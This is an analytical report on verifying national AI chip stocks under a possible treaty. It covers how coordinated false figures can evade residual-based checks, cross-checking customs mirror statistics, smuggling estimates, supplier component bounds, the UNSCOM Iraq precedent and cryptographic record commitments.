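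Nvidia's Hopper chips are a small example. The one unknown is the number of chips shipped, and the two figures are Nvidia's shipment count and its revenue from those chips. At an average price of $25,000, H has a single column containing 1 and 25,000. If Nvidia actually shipped 4 million chips, the figures should be 4 million chips and $100 billion, give or take honest errors.

When there are more figures than unknowns, the inspector can check the figures against each other. The usual method is to find the estimate x̂ of x that best fits all the figures, giving more weight to those with smaller errors. The residuals, z − Hx̂, are the gaps between the reported figures and the values that x̂ implies for them. The inspector takes the square root of the sum of their squares and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ.

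Control centres use this test to find faulty readings. If the honest errors are independent, normally distributed and of known size, the inspector can divide each residual by its figure's standard error. The inspector then chooses a rate of false alarms and looks up τ in a chi-squared table with m − n degrees of freedom, where m − n is the number of spare figures. With no spare figures, x̂ fits any data perfectly and the test can never raise an alarm.

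### Why a coordinated falsification leaves every residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat this test. Let a be the list of changes that a falsifier makes to the figures, with a zero for each figure left alone. The falsifier first decides how wrong the inspector's estimate should be. Call this c, the intended change to each unknown. The falsifier then sets

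a = Hc

so that every figure changes by exactly the amount that the false story requires.

The proof takes two steps. The best-fitting estimate is a fixed weighted combination of the figures, and if the figures change by Hc, the estimate changes by c. The inspector therefore obtains x̂ + c instead of x̂. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

because Hc cancels. Each residual is the same as before the falsification, so any test based on residuals gives the same answer as before. If the honest figures would have passed, the false ones pass too.

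Both falsifications in the earlier sections follow this rule. In the example where Nvidia hides a tenth of its Hopper chips, c is −400,000, and Hc lowers the shipment count by 400,000 and revenue by $10 billion. The invented state that hid 100,000 H100e changed its closing stock by the amount needed to keep the accounts in balance.

A state that uses a = Hc reports the same figures that an honest state with holdings of x + c would report, with the same honest errors. Any test that uses only z, whether or not it relies on residuals, therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm in both cases. To tell the two states apart, an inspector needs other information, such as a reading that the state cannot alter or good reason to think that x + c is implausible. The state could produce such figures without algebra by inventing a smaller stock and keeping a second set of books for it.

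The number of figures a falsifier must control depends on which ones they are. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters that Liu and colleagues tested, an attacker could usually change one chosen unknown by a chosen amount with only 10 meters. To introduce any undetected error, an attacker needed only four meters at the grid's weakest point. But attackers who controlled a random set of meters generally needed 30–70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. Liu and colleagues also proved that an undetectable falsification always exists if the figures outside the falsifier's control are fewer than the unknowns.

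The false account doesn't have to balance perfectly, since the test tolerates small discrepancies. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed that attackers can use this tolerance to introduce a larger error, or to introduce one when they can't satisfy a = Hc exactly. An inspector can limit this extra error by lowering τ, but this causes more false alarms and doesn't limit the part of the falsification that fits H exactly.

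Liu and colleagues assumed a linear model and an attacker who knew H. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that using a more realistic model, or keeping the model secret, would not restore the test. They studied the nonlinear equations that describe real alternating-current grids. The test measures how far the reported data lie from the set of data those equations allow, so false data inside or very close to that set will pass, however the attacker found them.

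To show that an attacker could find such falsifications without the detailed model, Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on 1,440 past sets of readings from each of several simulated grids. They gave it the general form of the power equations but not the properties of the individual lines. At the standard setting, 95.1% of its falsified data sets passed a test designed to pass 95% of honest ones. A detector trained on past data did slightly worse, passing 96.9%. When Xiao and Weng tripled the size of the falsification, 92.4% still passed the original test.

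These results come from simulations, and the accompanying proof assumes that the network reproduces honest data exactly, which it can't quite do in practice. Falsifications were easier to catch when the network had less past data to learn from, or when the attacker could change only some of the meters. Below a certain number of meters, the attacker's success rate fell sharply. Keeping the estimation method secret probably gives a chip inspector little protection, because a state has years of its own accounts to learn from and controls many of the figures it would need to change.

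### What carries over from grids to chip data

The balance of a chip stock is linear, and everyone knows its coefficients, which are 0, 1 and −1. This makes falsification easier than on a power grid, where an attacker has to discover a configuration that changes often and that power companies normally keep secret. Liu and colleagues also stress that a grid attacker must tamper with meters in guarded substations, whereas a declaring state's own agencies and firms already write many of the figures that an inspector would use.

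Other relationships between chip figures are less certain. An inspector may have to guess the average price, the number of processors per wafer or the H100e rating of a domestic chip. On a grid, physics and the layout of the network fix H, but here a state that influences the inspector's guesses changes H, even if every entry in z is true. This deception is an additional risk because the proof above doesn't cover it. An inspector could treat the price as another unknown, but revenue would then be the product of two unknowns and the model would no longer be linear. Xiao and Weng's work suggests that the nonlinearity wouldn't make the test safe.

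Chip data are also scarce. The simulated grid has 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, which leaves more than 800 spare readings. A chip account might have a dozen figures and almost as many unknowns, so the test would be poor at catching even honest mistakes. Its threshold would be doubtful too, because analysts would have to judge the sizes of the errors instead of getting them from meter calibration, and the errors may share a cause.

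Chip data arrive quarterly or yearly, whereas a grid operator needs continuous readings. A state therefore has months to reconcile its false figures before it publishes them. But it must then keep them consistent for years, and they may also have to fit figures it published before it had any reason to lie. For large stocks, I expect the difficulty of staying consistent to matter more than the extra time to prepare, but no one seems to have measured either effect.

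Some of the best evidence isn't numerical. US officials found unopened boxes of chips at Speedmatrix's data centre in Malaysia, and neither that discovery nor a whistleblower's account has an obvious row in H. Such evidence can expose a false account whose numbers are consistent, much as Liu and colleagues think experienced grid operators may notice anomalies that the test misses. The algebra therefore identifies false accounts that would pass the numerical checks, but some of them might still fail for other reasons.

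### Hiding 300,000 chips in accounts that balance

Suppose a state makes 1,000,000 chips in a year, exports 400,000 and deploys the other 600,000 at home. Call production P, exports X and domestic deployment D. To keep the example simple, it imports and scraps nothing, and all the chips are the same model. The inspector receives a figure for each of the three and checks that

D = P − X

There are three figures but only two unknowns, P and X, because D = P − X. The rows of H are (1, 0) for production, (0, 1) for exports and (1, −1) for deployment.

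If the state falsifies only D, reporting it as 300,000, the figures are out of balance by 300,000 and fail the check. If the inspector weights them equally, the best fit spreads the gap evenly, giving production of 900,000, exports of 500,000 and deployment of 400,000. The residuals are 100,000 each, so the inspector knows that something is wrong. But the inspector can't tell from the arithmetic which figure is false, and the fitted value of D is still 200,000 too low.

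A state that changes two or more figures together can avoid the alarm:

| Account | Production P | Exports X | Domestic deployment D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Production understated | 700,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Exports overstated | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Some of each | 900,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |

All four accounts balance. In the model, the state understates production with c = (−300,000, 0) or overstates exports with c = (0, 300,000). In both cases, Hc lowers D by 300,000. The state could also split the 300,000 between the two in any proportion.

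Suppose the inspector obtains an accurate record of exports that the state cannot alter. The state can no longer overstate exports, whether alone or combined with other false figures. But it can still report production of 700,000 and deployment of 300,000, and this account will match the export record. Seeing the match may make the inspector more confident in a false total.

A second independent export record wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the first. The inspector also needs an independent reading of production. The true values of P and X then imply that D is 600,000, which contradicts the state's figure of 300,000. Independent readings of P and D, or of X and D, would also determine both unknowns.

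Whether a false account can pass every check depends on the rank of H_s, the matrix made up of the rows of H for protected measurements (the readings from independent channels). Rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A falsification c leaves the protected readings unchanged only if H_s c = 0. If H_s has rank n, the only solution is c = 0, which means no falsification. If its rank is lower, some nonzero c also leaves those readings unchanged, and a state that can alter all the other figures can use it. Two export records have rank one because their rows are the same, while one export record and one production record have rank two.

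Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, use the term "basic measurement set" for a set of n readings that determines all the unknowns. According to *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, protecting one such set is necessary and sufficient to detect falsifications of the form a = Hc. The inspector can therefore leave the other figures unprotected and check them against the estimate from the protected set.

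Stopping every undetectable falsification can still require protecting most of the data. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) examines a test power grid with 17 meters and 13 unknowns. The operator would have to protect 13 meters to stop every undetectable falsification, but only three to stop those that change fewer than three meters. Protecting only three might be sensible against a hacker with limited access, but it would be much riskier against a government that could change five reported figures with a single instruction to Nvidia.

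If the inspector can't determine every unknown, it may be enough to determine the one that the treaty limits. Bi and Zhang make a similar point about defending the most important parts of a grid first. In the chip example, a complete and independent count of domestic deployment would determine D by itself. The state could still understate P and X by equal amounts, but it would gain nothing under a cap on domestic chips. However, D is usually the hardest of the three to count completely, since hidden chips could be in any building. Production and exports pass through fewer places, which is the main reason for estimating D from them.

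The rank condition also doesn't account for the size of the errors in the protected readings. Suppose the independent readings of production and exports each have a standard error of 5%, which is 50,000 chips for production and 20,000 for exports. If those errors are independent, the estimate of D has a standard error of about 54,000. A hidden 300,000 chips would stand out, but a hidden 30,000 could easily pass for ordinary error. Protected readings can therefore have the right rank and still be too imprecise for a particular treaty.

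### Compare the channels before pooling them

An inspector can waste a reading that is independent of the party by averaging it with all the other estimates. Suppose the true stock is 1,000,000 H100e. Four party-controlled estimates average 700,000, each with a standard error of 70,000. If the inspector treats them as independent of one another, their mean appears to have a standard error of 70,000/√4, or 35,000. The one reading that is independent of the party is 1,000,000, with a standard error of 200,000.

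The usual way to combine them is inverse-variance pooling, which weights each estimate by one divided by its squared error. For independent, unbiased estimates, this gives the most precise weighted average possible. Here the weights are:

| | Reading | Standard error | 1/error² | Share of weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of the four party-controlled estimates | 700 | 35 | 0.000816 | 97% |
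| Honest channel | 1,000 | 200 | 0.000025 | 3% |

The pooled estimate is about 709, with a standard error of about 34. Its 95% interval, roughly 641 to 777, excludes the true value by a wide margin. Adding the honest reading moved the estimate by only 9 and slightly reduced the reported uncertainty. Anyone who saw only the pooled result would not know that the best evidence pointed to a much larger stock.

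Allowing for correlation between the four estimates doesn't help much. Even if the inspector counts them as a single estimate with an error of 70, the pooled figure rises only to 733. The state can also increase the weight given to the estimates it controls by making them look more precise. If it arranged for the four estimates to agree more closely, so that each had an apparent error of 35, the honest channel's share of the weight would fall below 1% and the pooled figure would be about 702.

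It is better to compare the two groups first. They differ by 300, and the standard error of that difference is √(35² + 200²), or about 203. A gap of 1.5 standard errors could be due to chance, so it isn't proof of cheating (a later section discusses when a discrepancy should count). But the inspector now knows that the only honest channel disagrees with the rest, and can try to make it more precise. Until then, the inspector should report 700 and 1,000 separately. Pooling makes sense only when there is reason to believe that neither group is deliberately biased, and failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence of that when one of the standard errors is 200.

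Engineers have looked for estimators that can withstand some corrupt data. *Towards a Unified Resilience Analysis* (Han, Mo and Xie, 2016) points out that a single bad reading can ruin any linear estimator, including the pooled average. The median is safer. If three equally weighted sources estimate the same quantity, corrupting one can't push the median outside the range of the two honest readings. This protection disappears if one source outweighs the other two combined, because whoever controls that source then controls the estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei could be vulnerable to this, since it relies mainly on SemiAnalysis.

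The median doesn't help in the example above, because four of the five readings are false and the median would be close to 700. Mo and Sinopoli, in *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, studied the worst case for a single unknown, where an attacker knows the true value and can choose which readings to alter. As Han and colleagues summarise the result, if the attacker can alter at least half of the readings, the best estimator for that worst case discards them all. An inspector who knows which channel is honest can instead use that channel's reading of 1,000, with its error of 200. Knowing who controls each source may therefore be more useful than having another four estimates.

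### When the inspector doesn't know which sources are corrupt

The inspector won't always know which sources are corrupt. The declaring state may have pressured a foreign supplier, or a rival government may have exaggerated its own estimate. Suppose the inspector thinks that up to k sources may be corrupt. The inspector can then recover the truth only if the remaining sources still determine the unknowns after any 2k sources are removed, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proved.

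If up to k sources may be corrupt, recovering one unknown that every source measures directly takes 2k + 1 sources. That means three sources if one may be corrupt, or five if two may be. Suppose two export records show 400,000 and 700,000 chips, and one may be false. The inspector can't tell which record is wrong. If a third record also shows 400,000, and at most one of the three is false, the true number must be 400,000.

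The proof extends this argument to any number of unknowns. If two different answers, x and x′, can each explain the data by treating at most k sources as false, then together they treat at most 2k sources as false. The remaining sources are consistent with both answers, so they can't determine which is right. This can't happen if the data always determine the unknowns after any 2k sources are removed.

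The condition is also necessary. If removing some set of 2k sources leaves both x and x′ possible, a falsifier can falsify the figures from half of that set to fit x′ while the figures from the other half fit x. The inspector can't tell from the figures which half is false.

Detecting that something is wrong requires less than finding out what is true. Detection requires only that the unknowns can still be determined after any k sources are removed. The three figures P, X and D meet this condition for k = 1, which is why the state was caught when it changed only D. They don't meet the stronger condition for finding the true values, because removing two of the three leaves one figure for two unknowns.

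In that example, two sources for production, two for exports and one for deployment would be enough to recover the truth if they were separately controlled and at most one were corrupt. Removing any two of the five would leave three that determine both P and X. Four sources limited to the same three quantities wouldn't be enough. At least two would have to measure the same quantity, and removing the other two would leave a pair that determines only that quantity. But if the inspector knew that one production record and one export record were honest, those two would suffice.

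An inspector can check the condition for a real source-control table by trying every combination. This is impractical for large grids, but chip data is small enough to allow it. With 12 sources and k = 2, there are only 495 ways to remove four sources, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

Choosing k is harder because someone has to decide what counts as one source. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) allows the corrupt sources to cooperate, so the result covers coordinated falsification. In the table for the United States, Nvidia controls or influences five inputs. If the inspector counted each input separately, k would be at least five, and even a single unknown would require 11 sources. The proof works the same way if a source supplies several figures, so the inspector can instead group the inputs by who can alter them, as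 in the source-control table. This avoids the problem, provided each group still supplies enough information.

Grouping can also make k too small. If Washington could secretly influence both Nvidia and a foreign supplier, those two groups might lie together, and k would have to be two. Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the set of sources an attacker can reach stays the same over time. But a state may gain influence over more sources during a treaty, so k should cover every source that could become corrupt during the period examined.

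Their theorem also assumes that honest sources contain no error. Real sources do contain errors, so a small falsification can look like ordinary inaccuracy. Han and colleagues cite later work showing that if honest errors stay within known bounds, a limited number of corrupt sources can do only bounded damage. Nobody knows those bounds precisely for chip data, so the 2k rule is best used as a minimum requirement.

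The Huawei estimates don't meet this standard. If SemiAnalysis and the US Commerce Department meant to count the same chips, and the other analysts share SemiAnalysis's sources in China, then the estimates come from only two groups, the analysts and the US government. China might have steered the analysts, or the US government might have understated its own total. If either is possible, even very precise figures from both groups couldn't establish the true number of chips. The inspector would need a third estimate from sources that neither government could steer.

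## Obtain records the declaring state did not write or can no longer change

Every legally imported chip leaves records with a foreign exporter, a foreign customs office and usually several foreign manufacturers. The declaring state can't easily take those records back, and it can't secretly change its own old figures if someone abroad saved them before it had a reason to lie. An inspector who needs a source that neither side controls can start with these records. Most are incomplete, though, and some are false because a smuggler lied to the people who wrote them.

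### How to compare two countries' records

When a server crosses a border legally, the exporting and importing countries usually both record it. Economists call the two sets of records mirror statistics and compare them to find misreported trade. CFR's *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, an article about China's overall trade figures, explains that if two countries' figures keep diverging, one side is misreporting, and it is usually possible to tell which because the trading partner has different incentives. But honest records differ too, so an inspector has to account for the ordinary differences before treating a gap as strong evidence of misreporting.

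The inspector begins by matching customs product codes, whose first six digits are the same worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Nvidia puts complete systems under 8471.50 and accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, but warns that the codes can't separate an AI server from a cheap laptop. Two countries may file the same server under different codes, so it is safer to add up every plausible code on both sides.

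A server that leaves in December may arrive in January, but comparing totals over a year or two removes most of the mismatch this causes between export and import records. Exporters usually report the price at their own port, while importers add freight and insurance, so an accurate import figure should be slightly higher than the matching export figure.

When neither country misreports, the largest differences between export and import records probably arise because the two sides identify the partner country differently. An exporting country records where it believes the goods are going. Most importing countries, including China, publish imports by country of origin, meaning where the goods were made, even if they arrived from somewhere else. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to China, Malaysia correctly records an export to Singapore and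 China correctly records an import from Malaysia, so the two records don't match.

Trade data also track goods rather than companies. American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that South Korea, one of the world's main chipmakers, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan may go straight to Malaysia and never appear in US trade statistics. To check how many chips the United States received, an inspector would compare US import records with the export records of Taiwan and of any other country where companies assemble servers.

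Any remaining gap should be checked by year and by product, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The total gap between US and Chinese records of their trade from 2018 to 2024 is only 1.3%, but CFR found a sharp change partway through that period that the total doesn't show.

### The gap between Malaysia's and China's records

Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI made this comparison for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to the September 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Epoch says the gap is consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

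Valuation and timing can't explain much of the gap. If freight and insurance added 5%, China's $3.8 billion would be about $3.6 billion without them. Servers that left Malaysia in late 2023 and arrived in early 2024 would appear only in China's 2024 total, but an average month of this trade is only $160 million. Allowing for both still leaves a gap of almost $2.9 billion.

Country of origin is a more serious alternative explanation. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro, an American server maker, had begun shipping from new production lines in Johor, Malaysia, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. If distributors in Singapore or Hong Kong resold some of these servers to China, the two records would differ even if no one lied. An inspector could test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to those two places exceed the number they kept or sent anywhere other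 than China.

Free trade zones could also contribute. Goods in such a zone are technically not yet imported (TNW, 2026), and legitimate traders use the zones to regroup and redirect shipments. A country may leave this traffic out of its ordinary trade figures, depending on its statistical rules.

Smugglers also use the zones. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The servers had been declared as electric components. If such false declarations were common, Malaysia's records should show more components leaving for China than China's records show arriving. A component gap similar in size to the server gap, but in the opposite direction, would support the smuggling explanation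 much better than the server gap does alone.

Even a gap with no innocent explanation wouldn't give a chip count. In the largest smuggling indictment that Epoch has counted, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100e. At that rate, $3.2 billion of servers would hold about 180,000 H100e. They would hold only about 40,000 H100e if all their chips were H20s, a weaker model that Chinese companies could buy without a special US licence until April 2025. Some of the servers may have held no AI chips at all.

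The gap could also miss smuggled chips. If the importer declared the origin truthfully, a rack built in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia would appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so it would add nothing to China's recorded imports from Malaysia.

Individual shipping records identify the goods far better but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the server statistics. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that some of the valuable shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded weight, freight or insurance. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the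 total because it included only chips named in the documents.

If Epoch's explanation of the Malaysian gap is right, the figure that exposed the smuggling came from China, the state that received the chips. The smugglers had to deceive Malaysian and American officials, but had little reason to deceive Chinese ones, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China. For a treaty inspector, this may be the most important feature of the gap, because a treaty that capped China's stock would give Beijing a reason to hide the imports. If China then reported $0.6 billion instead of $3.8 billion, its false figure would match Malaysia's and the gap would disappear.

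The inspector would then have to look further up the route. According to Taiwanese government data reported in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Subtracting the chips that inspectors can find in Malaysian data centres, and those that Malaysia exported openly, would leave an amount for Malaysia's importers to explain. China doesn't keep the records this calculation starts from, so Beijing couldn't remove the discrepancy by changing its own customs data.

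### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, extends the use of customs data to many countries. It combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

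For an inspector, the explorer's main advantage is that many governments write the underlying records. But customs data record a chip's arrival in a country, not what happens to it afterwards. A chip that enters Malaysia legally and leaves in a box marked "components" would still be counted in Malaysia. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips in China made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Leaving them out would substantially affect an estimate of China's total share, which is only about 10%.

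The domestic production figures for China must cover chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and Chinese firms control much of the evidence about those chips. The explorer is therefore probably more useful for checking a state that imports nearly all its accelerators than one that makes many of its own.

### Smuggled chips, estimated from both ends

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated that smugglers had moved a median of 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent.

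Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its median detection rate is 25%, a guess partly informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, and the same known cases imply eight times as many chips at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Epoch's median estimate of diversion is 530,000 H100e.

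For resale, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. It allowed for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, mostly selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The resulting median is 700,000.

The two estimates are fairly close, but they share some evidence. The five cases that appear in both lists account for only about 9,200 of the 282,000 H100e. A larger overlap may come from the Financial Times's report that more than $1 billion of chips reached China within a few months of 2025. Many of the servers it described came from Super Micro, whose products are also central to the largest indictment, but Epoch can't tell how many were the same machines. Both methods are meant to count the same chips, so overlap isn't a problem in itself, but a false claim could have affected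 both estimates.

Shared judgement may matter more, because the same analysts chose both the detection rate and the number of chips per seller, with little data for either. If they expected smuggling to be large, both guesses could be too high.

The combined interval also depends on the assumption that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than both the diversion interval (180,000) and the resale interval (230,000), because a low draw from one estimate is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. If the errors moved together perfectly, the bottom of the combined interval would lie between 180,000 and 230,000 whatever the weights, and the top between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

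Other published estimates add little confirmation. Epoch based its resale model on Grunewald and Fist's work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Aqib Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100e also starts from the CNAS figure for 2024. A demand-side estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models, would be more independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes plans for one, but Chinese companies would probably supply many of the inputs.

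An inspector should keep the diversion and resale estimates separate because different governments can influence the evidence behind each, even though Epoch's average may be a sensible best guess today. US prosecutors and companies outside China supplied most of the diversion evidence, while the resale evidence comes largely from sellers inside China. Beijing could close the open market or tell sellers what to say to reporters, but this wouldn't change an American indictment. Washington, in turn, decides which smugglers to charge and when to announce the charges.

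A new smuggling case can change the estimated detection rate as well as the known total. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that in November 2026 The Information alleged that a network including Megaspeed had diverted about 240,000 chips. Reuters could not verify this. Epoch had counted only 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, so the allegation, if true, would greatly increase the known total. But it would also mean that investigators had detected a larger share of the smuggling than Epoch assumed, so multiplying the new total by the old factor of four would give too high an estimate.

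### What foreign suppliers' records can bound

Suppliers know how many parts they delivered, and no chip can exist without its parts. For any essential component,

maximum chips = (foreign deliveries + domestic production + opening stock of the component) ÷ amount needed per chip

Suppose a state starts with no high-bandwidth memory, makes none, and buys 4,000,000 stacks abroad. If each of its accelerators needs eight stacks, it can't have made more than 500,000 accelerators. If it declared 400,000, it would have to explain what happened to the other 800,000 stacks.

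The state might say that its factories ruined the missing memory. Suppose it received enough memory for 500,000 chips and lost 5% in assembly, so that it made 475,000. By claiming a loss of 20%, it could report 400,000 and hide the other 75,000. The inspector therefore needs evidence of the loss rate as well as the deliveries, and the firm that assembles the chips keeps records of the losses.

| Input | Main holders of the records | What the records bound | Main weakness |
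|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC in Taiwan; SMIC in China | Processors made, after allowing for defects | Phone and computer chips use the same factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | Accelerators with a known memory design | Stockpiles and claimed losses |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC in Taiwan | Finished high-end accelerators | Other firms can package chips too |
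| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands | Wafers a state could print | Very loose, because a machine can print many kinds of chip |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto wafers, and their records show how many chips a state could make, not how many it made. Suppose one machine makes 2 million exposures a year and each wafer needs 40 of them. The machine can then print 50,000 wafers a year. If each wafer holds 60 large processors and half are defective, that would yield 1.5 million working processors. Knowing that a state has ten such machines therefore hardly narrows the estimate of its chip stock. The records would narrow it much more if they showed that the state had none.

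The published data aren't detailed enough for most of these bounds. For example, Epoch AI tracks high-bandwidth memory in dollars, so an inspector would have to guess the price per stack to estimate the number of stacks. Delivery notes listing customers and quantities would avoid this, but the suppliers or their governments would have to hand them over.

These bounds weaken as a state makes more of the inputs itself. Suppose the invented state later imports 2,000,000 stacks of memory and makes 6,000,000 at home. It can build 1,000,000 accelerators, but foreign records account for only 250,000 of them. The state could hide 100,000 accelerators and keep its accounts balanced just by understating its own memory production by 800,000 stacks.

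Huawei has its chips made largely in China but still depends heavily on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 without that memory. Counting foreign memory would therefore be one of the best ways to check China's declared chip stock. But the United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, so much of the remaining supply may come from old stockpiles or from smugglers, who don't provide delivery records. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make enough memory themselves, the bound from counting foreign memory will lose most of its value.

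Foreign records are stronger evidence of the US chip stock now because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. They will weaken as production moves to TSMC's factory in Arizona, where US law would apply to the records. An inspector would then rely more on people inside the plants.

Suppliers of finished servers can trace individual machines. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack with 72 Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia, after reports that the rack was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte had an accurate record of the sale. It had also obtained export permits and a promise not to resell to restricted destinations, but the promise apparently did not keep the rack out of China.

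An inspector should treat the quantity sold and the final owner separately in any supplier's file. Outlook India reports that in October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China using false end-user documents. If the charges are right, the seller's invoices could give the correct number of servers but the wrong final owner. With enough serial numbers, an inspector could still search for the same machines in other countries' registers.

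### How foreign purchase records exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) used the same method in the 1990s to check Iraq's claim that it had never had an offensive biological weapons programme. The important input was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it too, so possession alone did not prove that Iraq had a weapons programme, but hospitals need far less of it than such a programme does.

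In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed its information and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this strengthened the suspicion that the Al Hakam factory had made biological warfare agents. In December the inspectors wrote to several governments to ask about sales. The news agency JTA reported that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium in the 1980s.

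The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts Iraq's imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, which left 20 to account for. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the unexplained amount at 17 tonnes that July. The sources don't explain the difference, but either amount was much too large to dismiss as a bookkeeping error.

UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had used at least some of its unaccounted-for materials in a banned programme. On 10 April the commission sent the Security Council a detailed report, transmitted in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had had an offensive programme. The chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence".

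The purchase records worked because Iraq had bought the medium abroad and couldn't change the sellers' copies. If inspectors had relied on Iraq's own import figures, its domestic account could have balanced. The inspectors could also weigh what was left at the sites.

But the records couldn't show what Iraq had done with the missing medium. In July Iraq still denied having put biological agents into weapons. It admitted this only in August, after a senior official defected. By October much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations, and UNSCOM had to revise some of its own assessments, according to a United Nations progress report (1995).

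Later events showed how such a balance can be misread. When inspections resumed in 2002, UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, still had a list of unresolved questions about missing material. Many governments took the gaps as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. Iraq had apparently destroyed them years earlier without keeping records good enough to prove it. A gap in a chip balance could likewise come from chips that a state scrapped without recording it.

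### Save the records before anyone has a reason to change them

An inspector can also use figures that the declaring state wrote before it had a motive to falsify them. The simplest way is to copy customs tables, company reports and shipping records before negotiations begin, and store the dated copies in several countries. Governments often revise trade data for ordinary reasons, so a later change wouldn't prove cheating, but an inspector with the old copy can ask about it.

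Such copies become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody scrapped any chips, chips from a year before a treaty would make up 40% of the stock when it took effect, and those from two years before would make up 16%. Someone would therefore need to keep copying the data until the talks start, though copies made as a treaty begins to look likely are less trustworthy.

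Once a state has agreed to take part, cryptography can fix its records without publishing them. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a digest. Changing one serial number produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. A company could proceed as follows:

1. At the end of each quarter, it adds a long random number to its ledger of chips and computes the digest. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and testing their guesses.
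2. It gives the digest to every treaty party on the same day, so that it can't show different versions to different people.
3. If an inspector later asks for the ledger, the company hands it over with the random number. The inspector recomputes the digest and checks that it matches.

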